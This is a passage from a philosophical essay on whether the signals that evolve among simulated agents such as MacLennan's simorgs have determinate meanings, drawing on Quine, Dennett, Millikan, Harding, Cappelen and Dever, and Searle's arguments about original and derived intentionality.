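Adding green shapes to the pictures would rule out Q in its present form, because "neither blue nor square" would fit a green circle as well as a red one. A defender of Q could change the meaning of 1 from "blue" to "some colour other than red" and make similar changes to the other symbols. Q would then fit again, but it would be even less simple.

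Looking inside the agents doesn't help much either. Suppose the same hidden unit becomes active when the receiver gets a 1 and when it sees something red. That seems to favour P, but a defender of Q could say that the unit stands for "not blue", or represents blue with the sign reversed.

Lewis refused to accept indeterminacy, but he did not extend that refusal to how an interpretation gets from words to whole sentences, which he treated as auxiliary machinery. This makes the indeterminacy here less serious. Either P or Q can be used to work out which picture a signal picks out. Compiling a dictionary of symbols requires choosing between them, and there is a good practical reason to choose P, which is easier to use, but that preference comes from the translator rather than from any fact about the agents.

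Two translations of a whole signal can also agree on every case and differ in meaning. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) gives the example that the species that have evolved hearts are the same ones that have evolved kidneys, but "has a heart" doesn't mean "has kidneys". In the mushroom world, "has this pattern" and "adds energy" likewise apply to the same mushrooms. An experimenter can separate the two by changing the program, as we did above, and see that the networks keep responding to the pattern. This shows what triggers the signal, but not whether it meant "has this pattern" or "adds energy" before the change.

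Dennett accepts indeterminacy for a different reason. Many animals, including fish and humans, have circuits that respond to vertically symmetric patterns. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature such a pattern usually comes from another animal facing the viewer. The circuit's signal could mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator". Dennett holds that when the evidence supports several accounts of what such a circuit is for, there is no further fact about which is right.

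According to *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Quine's thesis has almost nothing to do with any serious interest of Dennett's. The call example supports separating the two. A better record could reduce doubts about the call's function, for instance by showing how many points the forager saved by avoiding snakes and how many by avoiding wild dogs, but no record could help us choose between P and a repaired Q, because Q's defender can adjust it to fit whatever the record adds.

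### From the facts to the meaning

Even if Quine is wrong and the facts fix one meaning for each signal, we may not be able to read that meaning off the facts. A complete list of the moves in a chess game may fix who won, but a reader who doesn't know the rules can't tell from the list. To get from a record of signals to their meanings, we need a theory of which facts matter and how. We can apply both Skyrms's formula and Millikan's account of function to the sentry's record, but they give different answers.

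The record doesn't include such a theory. Dewhurst describes an account of computation in which a computer manipulates strings of digits, and we can specify both the digits and the parts that process them without saying that they represent anything. We can likewise specify a simorg's table completely without using the word "means".

Noble and Cliff go further and argue that communication itself is a concept at the level of intentions. In their view, any study of communication without a framework of that kind will be incoherent. They cite Rom Harré's report of primatologists who tried to avoid the language of intentions for the sake of objectivity and ended up using it anyway. Noble and Cliff claim only that we need the framework to say what we are studying, not that animals really have intentions.

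The code of some programs does seem to show what their output means. Cappelen and Dever describe a program that tests whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by every whole number from 2 to 5008. If no division works, it prints "5009 is a prime number". They say this output gets its meaning from how the program computes it, but they acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming one symbol in the code stands for the remainder after division. We can read this program because we already know the programming language and English, but nobody starts out knowing the simorgs' code.

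A defender of the argument could reply that a theory of content isn't an extra fact about the world. It may only spell out what we already mean by "meaning", so that anyone who understood the word well enough could work out the answer from the record. This may be true in principle, but the people who disagree about the sentry's call all understand the word.

Allen argues that researchers can study intentionality, the property of being about something, before philosophers agree on a theory of it. Chemists studied gold long before they understood atomic structure. They began with rough signs such as colour, density and hardness, and revised the category as they compared samples. A strict definition at the start would have assumed an answer to the question they were investigating. Allen proposes using philosophical theories of intentionality in the same way, as starting points for comparing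 animals, people and machines.

Transparent worlds are well suited to such comparisons because experimenters can test what each translation helps to predict. If we removed all the snakes from the sentry's world, climbing would only waste points, and selection would eventually eliminate the forager's response. If we removed the wind instead, the response would be more beneficial than before. Translating the call as "snake" therefore helps explain what keeps the system going, while "rustling grass" is better for predicting when the sentry will call tomorrow. So far, no single content explains everything about the call in the way that gold's atomic structure explains its various signs.

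Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) offers a theory of representation designed for trained networks. On her account, a component represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the component can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first condition with probes and the second with interventions. To test the third, they find or create cases in which the component indicates the wrong value and the network behaves as if that value were correct.

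This gives a more definite result than inspection alone. If a sender signals only shape, a unit in it that encodes colour carries information but fails the test of use. Harding still has to draw the criteria from philosophy and cognitive science. They also may not settle which of two similar meanings a signal has. If the sentry's hearing failed and it called in quiet grass, the call would be a misrepresentation whether it meant "rustling" or "snake".

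### Whether anything is left to settle

A deflationist can reply that we don't need a theory of content. On this view, once we know when the sentry calls, what the forager does and why the system persists, we can predict everything that will happen, and asking what the call really means gives us nothing more to find out.

Cappelen and Dever give this view to Alfred, an imaginary AI engineer. When a medical program prints "Malignancy chance = 73%", Alfred says that the program isn't telling anyone anything. He first suggests that the doctor who repeats the words is saying something, and then that the programmer is. The philosopher in the dialogue replies by describing a program that blinks a red light when it detects a stop sign. A perverse programmer leaves the code alone but decides that the light will now mean that a giraffe is present. If the programmer's intentions fixed the meaning,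 the program would now be detecting giraffes, and doing it very badly.

Emergent signals make it even less plausible that meaning comes from the programmer. MacLennan never decided what symbol 4 would be associated with. If he announced that it means "giraffe", this would have no effect on the simorgs, and we would learn nothing about them.

Alfred then changes his position and treats programs as "causal prods". He says all that matters is that the doctor operates when someone needs an operation, just as a hammer only has to drive in nails. This version fits simorgs well, because a simorg's response to a symbol is just an entry in a table. Cappelen and Dever argue that we could in principle describe people in the same way, so talk of content is no more dispensable for AI systems than for us, but they don't claim to refute Alfred.

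That comparison is weaker for simorgs, since there is far less for talk of content to explain in a 64-entry table than in a person. But such talk is also worth keeping because it can describe what different mechanisms have in common. Lewis's game has two perfect codes, and an agent with one has the wrong table for a population that uses the other. The tables differ, but "one signal for each situation" describes both codes. Noble and Cliff borrow Dennett's comparison with the concept of food, which biologists find useful although foods have little in common chemically. "Alarm call" similarly groups very different sounds and mechanisms.

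The deflationist can accept all this and still deny that each signal has one correct translation. A label such as "alarm" is useful because it leaves out the details that distinguish the translations "snake" and "rustling grass".

Dropping talk of content is harder for larger networks. Cappelen and Dever consider the proposal that the stop-sign detector doesn't represent stop signs, but is merely disposed to blink when one is present. Changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make such a detector fail, so it may instead be disposed to respond to some obscure pattern that happened to go with stop signs in training. Saying which disposition it has requires a theory of reliability, and they conjecture that a good one would be close to a theory of content. The deflationary view is strongest in the smallest worlds, because we can list a simorg's response to every possible input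 and the problem hardly arises.

### Whose meaning it is

Even a signal with an agreed translation might mean something only to the people watching. Philosophers distinguish derived intentionality, which comes from something else, from original intentionality, which does not. A book is about its subject because people write and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Conscious Entities points out that this only postpones the mystery, because the people's thoughts must be about something too. If those thoughts also got their content from elsewhere, the chain might never end without original intentionality.

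The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer can't get original intentionality by running a program. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers could satisfy Chinese speakers outside, although the person understands none of the answers. Searle concluded that a computer following such rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. A related objection is that simulating something doesn't produce it, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet.

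MacLennan designed his experiments partly with these objections in mind. He accepts that symbols in ordinary AI programs may have only the meaning that people give them. But he claims that his simorgs' symbols are different, because they affect which simorgs persist. He suggests, as an approximation, that something is meaningful if it is relevant to the survival of the community that uses the language. He refers to the community's survival rather than the individual's because some signals, such as a prairie dog's warning call, don't benefit the sender.

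MacLennan answers the hurricane objection by arguing that a computer contains real matter and energy, and that a program in effect sets the laws by which they change. If patterns in the machine last longer because they exchange signals, the signalling is real even though the simulated organisms, or simorgs, consist of electrical charge. He doesn't claim that simorgs are alive, but *Making Meaning in Computers* (MacLennan, 2007) describes the communication in such experiments as "genuine (i.e., not simulated)".

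This is a reasonable answer to the point about hurricanes, because a simulated calculator really adds, even though simulated rain isn't wet. If communication requires only that one thing emits a signal and another responds in a way that helps the first to persist, then simulated communication is real in the same way as simulated adding. But this doesn't answer Searle's main argument, which is about understanding. Nothing in the table of 64 entries suggests that a simorg understands symbol 4, and the symbol's relevance to survival doesn't add understanding. Less is also at stake than the word "survival" implies, since a simorg "dies" when the program replaces one table with another because of a score that MacLennan defined.

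Dennett attacks Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality. In his thought experiment, you want to live to see the year 2401, so you build a robot to protect your body while you hibernate. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots, and it has to make its own plans because you are asleep. A believer in original intentionality will say that the robot's goals and thoughts are only derived, because it exists to serve your purpose. But Dennett, following Richard Dawkins, says that evolution built humans as survival machines for genes, so if the robot's intentionality is derived for that reason, ours is too. Allen notes that in 1969 Dennett had argued only that the intentionality of computers was derived.

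*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality doesn't exist. The paper argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that we have only the derived kind if there is no distinction.

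The comparison with the robot also has a gap. A book gets its content from people who already have thoughts about its subject. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett himself stresses, so our thoughts cannot get their content from it in that way, even though it can explain why we have them.

The simorgs' code is somewhere between the book and the evolved animal. MacLennan gave it a purpose by deciding that matching another simorg's situation would earn points, much as the robot's owner decided what the robot was for. But he didn't decide that symbol 4 would go with situation 6, and he had to examine the results to learn that it did.

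Grim and colleagues built similar worlds and made a more modest claim. They say it is almost impossible to watch their networks without thinking of the sounds as meaningful, but that in their "more sober moments" they remember that these are blips on a screen, which may not literally mean anything. They don't consider this a failure, because a mathematical model of gravity can be useful without attracting anything.

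Even if MacLennan exchanged programs with Grim and colleagues, and they checked and agreed on every table and weight, they might still disagree about whether the signals really mean anything, because they have different views of what real meaning requires. But this dispute has little effect on translation. The evidence for translating a communicator's sound as "I was fed" rather than "open your mouth" is the same whether the sound literally has that meaning or only models a sound that does.
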